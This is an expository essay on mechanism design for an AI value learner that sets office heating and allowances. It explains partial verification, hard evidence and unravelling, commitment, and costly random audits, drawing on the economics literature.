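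A tolerance can still be useful if the learner doesn't require honest reports. In the private offices, the thermostat company could get every decision right with its two-degree tolerance, but only by using a rule that led people at 20 to lie.

The check also stops being useless if the learner gets more than a yes or no. A learner that sees the home settings can sort people by them, as if into very narrow bands. If honest people's ideals are always within two degrees of their home settings, the learner can ignore what people say, count everyone at their home setting, and again be wrong by at most two degrees. This removes the incentive to lie, but it also ignores honest corrections. For example, if Ana keeps her home at 18 to save money and truthfully says that she prefers 20, the learner will count her at 18.

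A check that blocks all lies in one direction satisfies the condition. Suppose the company confirms any statement at or above a person's home setting and none below it. If someone at 20 can pass as 22, and someone at 22 can pass as 24, then someone at 20 can pass as 24. This check solves the problem of the private offices. The learner can lower the heating for everyone who states 20 or 18, because people at 22 can no longer understate their ideal and nobody gains by overstating it.

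*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) uses the condition in a problem where an adviser can understate how good an option is but can't overstate it. For example, a hiring committee that cares about social skills must prove candidates' coding skills with certificates, which it can hide but not forge. With two candidates, the firm's best rule always lets the committee choose one of them, and lets it choose the other only if the certificates reach a cutoff. The committee has no reason to hide certificates, because hiding them can only reduce its options.

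If coding skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to what the committee likes, the cutoff is 0.5. The average skill of the person hired is 0.5625, compared with 0.5 if the committee can say anything and about 0.667 if the firm can observe skill. The one-sided check therefore recovers three-eighths of what the firm loses by not observing skill.

One-sided checks work less well when people want to lie in different directions. In the shared office, Ana couldn't state less than 20, but her colleagues could each state 24.5. That would raise the average to 23, which is what they want and one degree above the honest average. To make averaging safe, the learner would have to stop Ana from understating her ideal and her colleagues from overstating theirs. Fotakis and Zampetakis proved that some one-sided check can make a rule truthful for a given person exactly when the rule has no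 cycle of profitable lies, such as type a gaining by claiming b, b by claiming c, and c by claiming a. Averaging has no such cycle, but the direction in which Ana wants to lie depends on what her colleagues state, so the right check for her can change from one decision to the next.

### Checks in place of payments

Payments can also make honesty safe, but *Combinatorial Auctions without Money* (Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre) points out that they are sometimes morally unacceptable. A learner that can't use payments needs to know which lies it must be able to catch.

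*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) starts from a decision rule under which payments could get people to report truthfully. It calls a false statement *harmless* for a given type if it can never benefit a person of that type. The learner only needs to be able to catch the other false statements.

When a rule chooses between two outcomes without using chance, many lies can't benefit the person who tells them. Suppose the office will be set to either 20 or 23 degrees, whichever has the higher total value to the staff, and 20 is worth €4 more to Ana than 23. She can never gain by claiming that the difference is smaller, or that she prefers 23. So the learner only has to catch claims that she values 20 over 23 by more than €4.

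Averaging requires much more verification. If Ana's colleagues both state 26, she gains by stating anything below 20, and if they both state 14, she gains by stating anything above 20. Every lie could therefore help her, depending on what her colleagues state, so the learner would have to be able to catch every lie. Ceppi and colleagues also found that rules which use chance leave far fewer harmless lies than rules which don't, unless every possible result of the draw is itself a truthful rule. Randomisation can therefore make the best truthful rule easier to compute but require more verification.

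Ceppi and colleagues describe work by Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre on auctions where a simple check is enough. A government auctions licences to trade in various cities, and each company wants licences for one particular set of cities so it can sell its stock there. The government can inspect a winner's stock, so companies can't overstate what the licences are worth to them. Understating it only makes them less likely to win. If payments could make such companies report truthfully under a given rule for allocating the licences, inspection can do so without payments.

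Checking only for exaggeration no longer suffices if a company would accept either of two sets of cities. A company that prefers the first set might understate its interest in the second so that the government gives it the first, and inspecting its stock wouldn't expose that lie. Many of the people a value learner serves have several acceptable alternatives, so a check on exaggeration alone will often miss lies that benefit them.

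If a check is exact, the penalty can be mild. When Ana states 14 and the learner catches her, it can leave her out of the average. The office is then set to 23 degrees, which is worse for her than the 22 she would have got by being honest. Being left out is worse for her whatever her colleagues state, because including her true ideal always moves the average towards it.

Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, show that this penalty can work even when the learner checks only a few people. Suppose the learner sets the temperature halfway between the lowest and highest stated ideals. It then has to check only the two people who stated them. If either lied, it ignores that person and repeats the process with everyone else.

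They also designed a rule for choosing among m outcomes when people can value them in any way. It achieves at least 1 − ε of the highest possible total value by checking at most (ln m)/ε people, although honesty is then only approximately each person's best choice. For 13 possible temperatures and ε = 0.1, that means checking about 26 people, whether the building has 100 occupants or 100,000. Without any checks, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/13 of the highest total value. But the checks must detect even tiny lies, and a thermostat record that is consistent with a range of ideal temperatures can't do this.

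Checks can also be combined with payments. Fotakis and Zampetakis credit the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen with suggesting that partial verification could make more rules truthful. Nisan and Ronen designed mechanisms that pay people only after observing what they actually do. Their main example was a scheduler that divides jobs among machines with different owners so that all the work is finished as soon as possible. Each owner knows how fast their own machine is and would rather do less work. After the jobs are done, the scheduler pays each owner for the time their machine took, plus a bonus that falls by one hour's pay for every hour until the last job is finished. For each owner's bonus, it calculates the finishing time from that owner's observed performance and the times the other owners stated.

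Suppose there are three equal jobs, and machine A needs two hours for each while machine B needs four. If both owners are honest, A does two jobs and B does one, and everything is finished after four hours. If A's owner claims to need five hours per job, the scheduler gives A only one job, and B finishes the other two after eight hours. The payment for A's working time cancels its cost, so the owner loses four hours' pay from the bonus. If A's owner instead claims to need only one hour per job, the scheduler gives A all three, records that they took six hours, and reduces the bonus by two hours' pay compared with honesty.

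The payments give each owner the same goal as the scheduler, as in an assistance game. A value learner could try similar payments where a stated preference has consequences it can measure later. If Ana says that she would work on Saturdays if the office were heated, it could heat the office and settle the payment after seeing how often she comes in. It can't do this for her ideal temperature, because nothing she does afterwards directly measures how comfortable she was.

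## What changes when people bring their own evidence?

In the examples so far, the learner got its records from someone other than Ana, such as the thermostat company. It could instead ask Ana to share her heating bills, calendar or past messages, and let her refuse. Such records are *hard evidence*, which a person can show only if certain facts about them are true. Ana can't show a bill she never received, but she can withhold a real one, so the learner has to interpret her silence as well as what she shows.

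### What silence gives away

Suppose the employer pays people who work from home a monthly heating allowance, and the learner wants each allowance to match what a warm home is worth to that person. That value is €10, €20, €30, €40 or €50, each equally common. Everyone wants the largest possible allowance and would claim €50, so the learner ignores claims without evidence. Everyone also has heating bills, and we assume for now that these prove the exact value. The learner pays that value to people who show their bills and pays everyone else the average value of the people who show nothing.

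| Values of people still silent | Allowance for silence | Who shows their bills next |
|---|---|---|
| €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 | €30 | People at €50 |
| €10, €20, €30, €40 | €25 | People at €40 |
| €10, €20, €30 | €20 | People at €30 |
| €10, €20 | €15 | People at €20 |
| €10 | €10 | Nobody else gains |

Each time the people with the highest remaining value show their bills, the average among the rest falls, which gives the next group a reason to show theirs. The learner eventually knows everyone's value without demanding any bills, but a request that leaves people so little choice threatens their privacy.

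Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, using the case of a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The key assumption is that everyone knows the seller has the information, as Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) point out in *Evidence Games*.

### When silence stays ambiguous

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped this assumption. Suppose half the staff have no bills, perhaps because their landlord pays for the heating, and that they value warmth the same on average as everyone else. The learner can't distinguish them from people who are hiding their bills. People with bills who value warmth at €30 or more still show them, but those who value it at €10 or €20 now hide theirs. Out of every ten staff, seven are silent: five without bills, whose average value is €30, and two who are hiding them. Each silent person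 gets (5 × 30 + 10 + 20)/7, or about €25.70. Someone hiding a value of €20 therefore gains about €5.70, while someone without bills who values warmth at €50 gets only about half that value.

Unravelling also stops early if showing evidence is unpleasant enough. Suppose again that everyone has bills, but finding them and letting an employer read them is as unpleasant as losing €12. People at €50 and €40 still show theirs. If only the three lowest groups stay silent, people who stay silent get €20. Showing the bills would leave a person at €30 with the equivalent of €18, so that person stays silent and the learner can't tell the three groups apart.

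People can also choose extracts that favour them. Hart and colleagues give an example in which a dean sets a professor's salary. One type of professor has had a paper accepted and has a market value of 102. Another has had one paper accepted and one rejected, and has a market value of 42. Both show only the acceptance. The first type is four times as common, so the dean pays both the average value, 90. Ana could likewise share the messages in which she complains about the cold office and leave out those in which she says it is fine.

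The learner can make it harder for people to leave out evidence by asking for records in which a gap would be visible. If it asks for twelve consecutive monthly bills, it can detect that July is missing, but it can't tell whether Ana has left out messages about the temperature, because it has no record of how many she wrote.

### Checking one part of a claim

Sometimes the learner can examine only part of the evidence. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must accept or reject a request that depends on two facts, but who can check at most one of them.

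Suppose Ana wants the office heated on Saturdays. Her calendar gives a score for how often she would come in, and her thermostat log gives one for how much the cold bothers her, both from 1 to 9. The request is justified if the scores add up to at least 11. All 81 combinations are equally likely, Ana wants the heating whatever her scores, and the learner can open only one of the two records. The numbers come from a card game that Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) used to test the theory in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*.

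The best rule is for the learner to ask Ana for both scores and reject her request if the scores she reports total less than 11. Otherwise, it checks the higher one and agrees if she reported it truthfully and it is at least 7. This rule wrongly grants the request if her scores are 7 and 1, and wrongly rejects it if they are 6 and 5. It makes 15 mistakes in the 81 cases, compared with 20 if the learner ignored what Ana said, always opened her calendar and agreed whenever the calendar score was at least 6. Her claim is useful even though she may be lying about the lower score, because the learner can use it to find her best evidence.

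Glazer and Rubinstein later showed that the listener can do just as well by letting the speaker choose which fact to reveal. In the experiment by Burdea and colleagues, people who could choose a card to show almost always showed the higher one. The people judging the request didn't always make the best use of this, and they earned about the same whether they or the speaker chose the card.

However, the learner may have an incentive to break the rule. Suppose Ana claims scores of 7 and 4, and her calendar confirms the 7. If people exaggerate no more than they need to, those with 7 and 3, 7 and 2, and 7 and 1 will all claim 7 and 4 too. Only one in four such claims is justified, so the learner would do better to reject them all. The learner can keep to the rule without a promise if people vary their lies, so that those with 7 and 3 claim 7 and 6, those with 7 and 2 claim 7 and 5, and only those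 with 7 and 1 claim 7 and 4. Half of the people making each claim are then telling the truth, and the learner has no reason to change its response. But as Burdea and colleagues note, there are many other equilibria, and no obvious reason for people to settle on this one.

### When the learner needs to make promises

A learner *commits* to a rule if it fixes the rule in advance and follows it even when it would later prefer to do something else. In the allowance example, committing gains the learner nothing. Suppose again that half the staff have no bills. To get people at €10 to show their bills, the learner would have to promise them at least as much as they would get by staying silent. But it only wants to identify them so that it can pay them less.

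Hart and colleagues proved that the decision-maker gains nothing from commitment in a class of such problems. Their theorem requires that people of every type want the largest possible reward. For any mixture of types, there must be a single reward that is best for the decision-maker, who must do worse the further the reward is from that level in either direction. People must also be able to show all their evidence, and the nested range condition must hold, as it does when people can leave out parts of their evidence.

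The theorem also assumes that people slightly prefer to show all their evidence when hiding some would serve them equally well. Without this assumption, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody shows any evidence because the decision-maker would interpret it unfavourably. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in almost all of these games by assuming instead that people of different types will jointly change what they show if they would all gain.

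*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to decisions that affect several people, some of whom may want opposite things. In one of its examples, a government is deciding whether to build a hospital, and residents can prove they would value it by showing records of past emergency visits. The result requires that a person consider the same outcomes equally good whatever their type, so that their possible types differ only in which direction they prefer. This condition always holds for a yes-or-no decision. The result also requires that each person's type be independent of the others' and that the decision-maker maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

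Under these conditions, the learner needs neither commitment nor randomisation. In at least one optimal mechanism, each person also does best by being honest and showing all their evidence, whatever the others do. Without commitment, people may hide unfavourable evidence, but the learner can still reach the same decisions.

Preferences about temperature don't fit these conditions, because people have different ideal points. A heating version of an example from Hart and colleagues shows why this matters. A private office has one of two equally likely occupants:

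- One has no thermostat log and wants as much heat as possible. Taking energy costs into account, the learner would choose 24 degrees.
- The other has a log and wants 22 degrees, but the learner would choose 18.

If the learner decides after seeing the evidence, the second person hides the log, since 24 is closer to 22 than 18 is. The learner can't tell the two people apart, so it sets 21 degrees, which is three degrees from its own choice in either case. If it instead commits beforehand to 18 degrees for anyone who shows a log and slightly more than 26 for anyone who doesn't, the second person prefers to show the log. The learner then matches its own choice when it sees a log and overheats the office by about two degrees when it doesn't.

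This works only if the learner does what it promised. When nobody shows a log, the first person must be there, and 24 is then the best setting by the learner's own objective. A learner designed to choose the best action given its current beliefs will choose 24, so its designers would have to build in a commitment to the promised setting.

Commitment can help a learner who can use lotteries, even if everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an example with three outcomes and two types of person, one of which is especially keen to avoid the worst outcome. Only this cautious type has extra evidence. The learner can promise the middle outcome to anyone who shows the extra evidence and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes to anyone who doesn't, so the cautious type shows it. Without commitment, the learner would respond to the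 evidence with the worst outcome, so the cautious type would hide it.

Commitment may also be more useful with real people than the theory predicts. Osun and Ozbay, in an article also called *Evidence Games*, tested the equivalence in the laboratory and found that commitment improved outcomes. They attribute this to people's aversion to lying. According to Bates White's summary of the article, people averse to lying may show unfavourable evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a decision-maker can benefit from this by committing to a suitable reward scheme.

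The results on commitment don't carry over to checks that the learner pays for, as Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) note in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*.

### What past choices prove

Heating bills are hard evidence only of what a person spent, although the allowance example assumed that they prove what warmth is worth to that person. Similarly, a record of emergency visits proves that a resident needed a hospital in the past, but someone injured in a single accident may have little use for one now. Erlanson and Kleiner distinguish information based on hard facts from private information that a decision-maker can learn only by giving people a reason to reveal it. Preferences are their main example of the second kind.

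Suppose that for every three people with low heating bills who value warmth at €10 a month, there is one who values it at €50 but can't afford it. If the learner sees only the bills, its best estimate for all four is €20. The person who can't afford heating then loses €30 a month compared with an accurate allowance, and the other three gain €10 each. All four would say that they like warmth but are short of money, and the learner can't work out from the bills who is lying. Unravelling doesn't solve this, because it only makes people reveal their records, and all four have the same record.

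More evidence can help. If the person who values warmth at €50 provides bank statements proving that they lack money, the learner can raise their allowance to €50 and lower the other three to €10. But the learner now needs to see people's finances to set a heating allowance, and it will draw conclusions about anyone who refuses to share them.

### People with little to show

People who have just moved out of their parents' home, share a thermostat or pay for everything in cash may have little evidence of their preferences. Their position gets worse as records become more common. In the allowance example, staff who show no bills receive €25.70 when half the staff have none, €17.10 when a tenth have none, and €11 when one person in a hundred has none. In each case, warmth is worth €30 on average to the people without bills. As their numbers shrink, a larger share of the people who show no bills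 are hiding them, and the learner can't tell the two groups apart.

Hart and colleagues conclude from their theorem that courts should be allowed to count a defendant's silence against them. In games like theirs, promising to ignore silence can't make decisions more accurate. But they measure accuracy across everyone, and the errors can fall heavily on a few people. When a tenth of the staff have no bills, paying those who stay silent €17.10 rather than €30 reduces the average squared error across all staff from 110 to 46, but raises it from 200 to 365 for people without bills. An employer that cares about treating newcomers fairly could reasonably choose to pay €30, even though that rule is less accurate overall.

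The learner can't solve this by being generous only to people who lack evidence, because anyone with unfavourable bills can claim to have none. Ball and Kattwinkel explain that, similarly, a decision-maker can reserve a benefit for people who pass a test, but not for people who fail it, because anyone can fail on purpose. The learner needs evidence that a person has no record, such as a lease showing that they moved in last week or that the landlord pays for the heating. If everyone without bills had such a document and nobody else could get one, the learner could pay them €30, and unravelling would reveal everyone else's values.

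People with unusual histories do have records, but the learner may misinterpret them. A night worker's thermostat log shows a cold home every evening. If the learner was trained mostly on logs from people who work during the day, it will infer that this person likes the cold, and another year of the same log will make it more confident. A work rota would explain the pattern, but the night worker won't think to show it unless they know the learner is making this mistake.

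## Whom should a learner check, and how often?

When records don't settle what someone wants, the learner can investigate. It could ask a manager to interview Ana, or give her a private room with free heating for a week and see where she sets the dial. Economists call this *costly verification*, meaning that the learner can pay to find out a person's type. Assume for now that an investigation always finds the truth and that Ana doesn't put on an act for it. The learner then needs to know how few people it can investigate and still make lying unprofitable.

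### Why random checks are cheaper

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered cases such as a firm that borrows money, where only the firm knows its profit unless there is a costly audit. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on the profit, because the firm would report whichever profit meant the lowest repayment. If each report must either always or never lead to an audit, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, with an audit only when the firm says it can't pay. An office learner that worked this way might treat everyone as preferring 22 degrees unless they asked for something else, and investigate everyone who did.

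That is more checking than the learner needs. Townsend showed that random audits can do better, and called this a major criticism of his own fixed scheme. In the office example, Ana loses 4 if everyone is honest, and nothing if she states 14 and isn't caught. If the learner catches her and drops her statement, the office goes to 23 degrees and she loses 9. If the learner always checks, she therefore loses 5 more by lying than by being honest, though any extra loss would deter her. If the learner checks with probability p, she loses 9p on average by lying, which is no better than honesty when 9p ≥ 4, so checking four statements in nine is enough.

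This rate deters anyone in a three-person office from lying, whatever the others state. An honest person ends up at most two-thirds as far from their ideal as they would if they were dropped, so they lose at most 4/9 as much, and no lie can reduce their loss below zero. The learner makes 1.3 checks per decision on average instead of three.

At a checking rate of exactly 4/9, Ana does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that indifferent people will do whatever is worst for the checker. There may then be no best rate, because every rate above the borderline deters lying, and a slightly lower one would always do so with less checking. In practice, the learner should check a little more often than the formula requires.

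*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) found that an efficient scheme for collecting money from someone whose wealth is unknown generally includes random audits. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) found that efficient audits are non-random only if the scheme works like a simple debt, in which people pay a fixed sum, or everything they have if that is less.

Border and Sobel's schemes also generally give people a rebate after an audit. Like a penalty for lying, a reward for honesty deters misreporting. Suppose the learner counts Ana's statement twice whenever a check shows that she told the truth. If it checks nobody else, the office is then at 21.5 and she loses only 2.25. The checking rate needed to keep her honest falls from 44% to 37%, although the double counting makes the decision slightly worse for the group.

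### How the penalty changes the rate

The required checking rate is the gain from an undetected lie divided by how much worse off the liar is when caught than when undetected. Ana gains 4 by lying undetected, so her rate is 4 divided by that loss, which depends on what the learner does when it catches her.

| What the learner does | Ana's loss if caught | Share of statements to check |
|---|---|---|
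| Counts her at her true ideal | 4 | All |
| Drops her statement that day | 9 | 4 in 9 (44%) |
| Drops her statements for 5 days | 29 | 4 in 29 (14%) |
| Drops her statements for 20 days | 104 | 1 in 26 (4%) |

For each day after the first, the table adds the 5 she loses compared with being honest and included. If the learner merely corrects her false statement, she loses nothing by misreporting, so she will stop only if the learner checks every statement.

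Fines work in the same way. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, catching one evader in 21 would be enough to remove the expected gain from evading. Townsend observed that if there were no limit on the penalty, audits could be almost as rare as one liked. But a huge penalty is dangerous if a check ever wrongly identifies an honest person as a liar.

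Dropping a statement is a weak penalty in a large group. If Ana has nine colleagues who all prefer 23 degrees, the learner must check her 63% of the time to stop her from stating 14. With 99 such colleagues, it must check her 66% of the time. One statement among a hundred barely affects the temperature, so Ana loses little if hers is dropped. Her lie also does less damage, but a hundred people who reason like her can do a lot of damage together.

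The learner can also make fewer checks by guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, studied students who report their own marks for a home exam, where the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retest. Their rule gives everyone at least a minimum mark, g, and never checks anyone who claims g or less. It checks a higher claim, x, with probability (x − g)/(x + f), where f is the fine for a false claim, on top of losing the mark.

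The same formula works for the heating allowance. The allowance should match what warmth is worth to each person, and the five values from €10 to €50 are equally common. Anyone the learner catches exaggerating gets nothing and may also have to pay a fine.

| Claim | Minimum €10, no fine | Minimum €20, no fine | Minimum €10, fine €50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| €20 | 50% | 0% | 14% |
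| €30 | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| €40 | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| €50 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 54% | 29% | 23% |

With a €10 minimum and no fine, a person at €10 who claims €50 goes undetected one time in five, so lying earns €10 on average, the same as honesty. Raising the minimum to €20 nearly halves the number of checks and overpays only the people at €10. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule improves on this trade-off between accuracy and checking, provided that honesty is always safe, honest people never get less than they should, and the maximum fine is fixed.

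If some people placed no value on warmth and the learner couldn't fine anyone, the learner would have to check every request for money to pay everyone the right amount.

### Choosing one person without payments

A value learner often can't use money. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best way to give one thing to one of several people who all want it, when the only tool is a costly check. They point out that charging for it may defeat the purpose, as it would if a government built a hospital to serve the poor and then gave it to the town that paid most.

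Suppose the office has one spare heater and three people want it. The benefit to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check takes effort worth 18 on the same scale. The best rule is a *favoured-agent mechanism*, in which the learner chooses a favoured person in advance, say Ana. If neither of her colleagues claims more than 60, Ana gets the heater without a check. Otherwise, the learner checks whoever made the highest claim, and that person gets the heater if the claim is true.

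To see why the cutoff is 60, suppose the higher of the colleagues' claims is exactly 60. Giving Ana the heater unchecked produces an average benefit of 50. The learner could instead check the highest of the three claims. Four times in ten that will be Ana's, with an average benefit of 80, or 62 after subtracting 18 for the check. Otherwise it will be the colleague's, with a benefit of 60, or 42 after the same subtraction. The average is 0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 42 = 50, so the two options are equally good, and checking is better if the colleague claims more.

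Over all possible cases, this rule gives an average benefit of 60.2 after costs, compared with 57 for always checking the highest claim and 50 for never checking. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because an exaggeration can win the heater only if it leads to a check.

Ben-Porath and colleagues found that a person is more likely to be the favoured one if they are hard to check, or if their benefit is likely to be high or is easy to predict. Their model assumes that people can't affect how hard they are to check, but in a real office they often can. For example, Ana might refuse to share her records in the hope that the learner will make her the favoured one.

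### A vote that allows specific claims

More often, a learner makes one decision for a whole group. Erlanson and Kleiner studied the choice between a new policy and the status quo, and found the rule that gives the highest expected value after checking costs. People either cast a plain vote, which has a fixed weight, or claim a specific value. The learner reduces each claim by the cost of checking it, then adopts the policy if the total weight for it exceeds the total weight against it. The learner checks a claim only if it is *decisive*, meaning that the person would have lost with a plain vote.

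Suppose the office is deciding whether to heat the building on Saturdays. Ana wants the heating, while her colleagues Ben and Chloe would rather spend the money on something else. A check costs €4 and a plain vote counts as €16. That would be the best weight for two voters whose values are spread evenly between −€50 and €50, but the best weight for three is harder to calculate.

| | True value | What they say | Weight |
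|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €45 | Claims €45 | 41 |
| Ben | −€12 | Votes no | −16 |
| Chloe | −€24 | Claims −€24 | −20 |

The weights add up to 5, so the office gets the heating. A simple majority would have rejected it, although the heating is worth €9 to the three of them together. If Ana had cast a plain vote, the total would have been −20, so her claim is decisive and the learner checks it. Chloe's claim didn't get her what she wanted, so the learner has no reason to check it. Ben doesn't make a claim because his would count for only 8.

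If the heating were worth only €30 to Ana, an honest report would leave it off, since 26 − 36 is negative. Claiming €45 wouldn't help, because the learner would check the claim and still leave the heating off. The rule allows some inefficient decisions to reduce checking. If Ana's true value were €38, for example, the weights would add up to −2 and the learner would reject heating that was worth €2 to the group.

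A more serious weakness is that people can protect each other's lies. Suppose Ana's value is −€45, and Ben's and Chloe's are €12 each. If everyone is honest, the weights are −41, 16 and 16, and the heating stays off. If only Ben claims €50, his claim is decisive and the learner catches him. But if Ben and Chloe both claim €50, the total is 51. Neither claim is decisive, because the total would still be 21 if either of them had cast a plain vote. The learner therefore checks nobody and turns on the heating, which leaves the group €21 worse off. Erlanson and Kleiner give a similar example, and conclude that their rule gives people a reason to be honest only if they expect the others to be honest.

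Occasional random checks on such claims wouldn't necessarily deter Ben and Chloe. The worst the learner can do to them is leave the heating off, which is also what happens if they are honest. As with Ana when the learner merely corrects her statement, any chance of escaping a check makes the lie worth trying.

### When there aren't enough checks

Sometimes the learner can make only a fixed number of checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a case with more identical objects to give out than checks available.

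Suppose ten people want four heaters and the learner can check two people. It could check the two with the highest claims, give them heaters if they are honest, and allocate the other two heaters by lottery. Someone with a low value would have a one-in-four chance of a heater if they were honest and no chance if they lied, which deters lying more than necessary. The learner can therefore give three heaters on merit in some decisions, checking two of the three winners at random. In those decisions, a liar would escape one time in three, while an honest person with a low value would have a one-in-seven chance of winning the last heater. Honesty is still the better choice on average as long as the learner does this in no more than 57% of decisions and doesn't say which ones.

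The best rule is similar, but it uses two cutoffs to decide how many people win on merit. People who find out what others have claimed can undermine it. If someone with a low value knew there were enough very strong claims to use up all the heaters, they would have no chance in the lottery and might as well lie. The learner should therefore keep claims secret until it has decided.

For a good the learner can divide, such as a heating budget, *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) combines targeted random audits with changes to the amounts people get. Again, the learner makes up for missing checks by giving people less reason to lie.

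### When the penalty is too small

The rules for sharing out heaters assume that the learner checks before it acts, so it can refuse a liar. If it finds out only later, the liar has already received part of the benefit. Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, models this by letting the principal take back only a fraction of what a liar gained.

If the learner can take a heater back only halfway through the winter, someone with a weak claim can pretend to have a strong one and enjoy half the benefit even if the learner always catches them. To keep that person honest, the learner can't give the strongest claimant more than twice the weakest claimant's chance of getting the heater. If the learner could take back only a tenth of the benefit, the strongest claimant's chance could be at most about 1.1 times the weakest's, so claims would hardly affect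 who gets the heater.

Li found that this makes the best rule depend on the number of claimants. With few, the learner can still choose the highest claim above a cutoff, but with many, it should shortlist everyone above the cutoff and some people below it, then draw lots. The lottery treats strong and very strong claims alike, because favouring the very strong ones would make exaggeration too attractive.

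If the learner makes many decisions for the same people, it can penalise misreporting in later decisions, for example by ignoring Ana's statements for a week. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, studied a planner that repeatedly gives a resource to one of several people, can't charge them or take it back, and doesn't know in advance how much each of them tends to value it. The planner may audit the winner afterwards. For a fixed number of people, the total welfare lost stays below a limit however many decisions the planner makes, and the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Going from a thousand decisions to a million would only double the bound on audits. The planner also has to estimate how often each person would win if everyone were honest, and people could distort that estimate by lying.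 Dai and colleagues therefore let people flag wrong estimates, and proved that doing so is in their interest.

This suits a value learner well, since many of its decisions are small and frequent. It does not help with a decision that people make together only once, such as whether to move an office to another city.

### Will the learner carry out the threat?

A learner meant to serve people can punish them mainly by ignoring what they want, which goes against its purpose. When it drops Ana's statement, the total loss in the office is 9. If the check has revealed that her ideal is 20, the learner could include her and reduce the total to 6, and a learner that always minimises total loss will do so. Ana then loses 4 whether she is honest or caught misreporting, so the threat of being ignored no longer deters her.

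Checks are also hard to keep up. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains that once a contract gets people to report truthfully, a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest. A learner that expects only honest statements will therefore stop checking, and people will start to lie when they notice.

Suppose the designers fix the penalty but let the learner decide whether to check, and each check is as burdensome as one unit of discomfort. Catching Ana's lie and dropping her statement reduces the total loss from 18 to 9, so checking someone who states 14 is worthwhile only if the chance of a lie is at least one in nine. In equilibrium, one in nine of these statements is a lie, and the learner checks four in nine of them. Making checks less burdensome would reduce the lying but never end it.

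Commitment matters less for the penalty in Erlanson and Kleiner's vote. If the learner catches Ana exaggerating, it leaves the heating off, as it would have if she had been honest, so it has no reason to relent. But because this penalty leaves her no worse off than honesty would, the learner has to check every decisive claim. With a harsher penalty, the learner could make fewer checks, but it would have more reason not to impose it.

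One solution is to limit what the learner finds out. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, treat the information a designer gets from a mechanism as part of the design, because it affects what the designer will want to do next. Under Fotakis and colleagues' rules, a check reveals only whether a statement is true. If the learner discovers that Ana's 14 is false but not that her ideal is 20, it can't simply put the right number into the average. It could still guess that she prefers a cooler office than her colleagues do, so limiting what it finds out makes it easier for the learner to carry out its threat but doesn't guarantee that it will.

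Developers could also write the checking rate and the penalty into the software. Das and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, rates fixed in advance do as well as rates that respond to people's claims, so fixing the rate need not give worse results. But staff have to believe that the software follows the policy, and Pollrich notes that it is extremely difficult to monitor whether someone is following a random audit policy. Ana would have to watch dozens of decisions before she could tell a rate of four in nine from one in three. An outside auditor who can inspect the code and its logs could reassure her sooner.

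### Can a check settle a preference?

A more basic objection to using these results for a value learner is that Erlanson and Kleiner distinguish hard facts from preferences and introduce costly verification as a model for the facts, such as the savings two companies expect from a merger. If they are right to treat preferences separately, a learner trying to learn Ana's ideal temperature should look for a better voting rule instead of checking her report.

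Their model doesn't require this division. A person's type can be how much they value a public good, and one version of the principal maximises the sum of these values across everyone. But the model does require a procedure that reveals each value exactly. An investigator can confirm that Ana worked 20 Saturdays last winter, but no document shows that heating the office on those days was worth €45 to her rather than €30.

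Some preferences follow closely from facts. Fotakis and colleagues give the example of deciding where to put a public facility when each person wants it near their home. A certificate of address shows what that person wants. An office learner could likewise confirm that someone has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous, or that they work at a desk by the window. Such facts would be hard to invent and could justify giving a person's statement more weight.

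For the rest, the learner would do better to ask about something it can check. An investigator can confirm the answer to "How many Saturdays did you work last winter?", so random checks can keep people honest about it. But the learner then has to decide for itself how much a Saturday in a warm office is worth, and it will get this wrong for someone who stayed at home last winter because the office was too cold.

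## What if the check makes mistakes?

Few records of behaviour are a nearly perfect test of whether someone told the truth. How people heat their homes depends on money, habit and company as well as taste, so a check based on what Ana does will miss some lies. It will also sometimes raise a *false alarm*, marking a truthful statement as false.

Suppose the check catches Ana's lie with probability q and raises a false alarm about her honest statement with probability a. As before, she loses 4 if she states 20 and the learner counts it, nothing if she states 14 and gets away with it, and 9 if the learner drops her statement. To keep the sums short, assume that the learner makes no mistakes about her colleagues. If it checks her with probability p, honesty costs her 4 + 5pa on average, because a false alarm raises her loss from 4 to 9. Lying costs her 9pq. Honesty is at least as good when 9pq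 ≥ 4 + 5pa, or

p ≥ 4/(9q − 5a).

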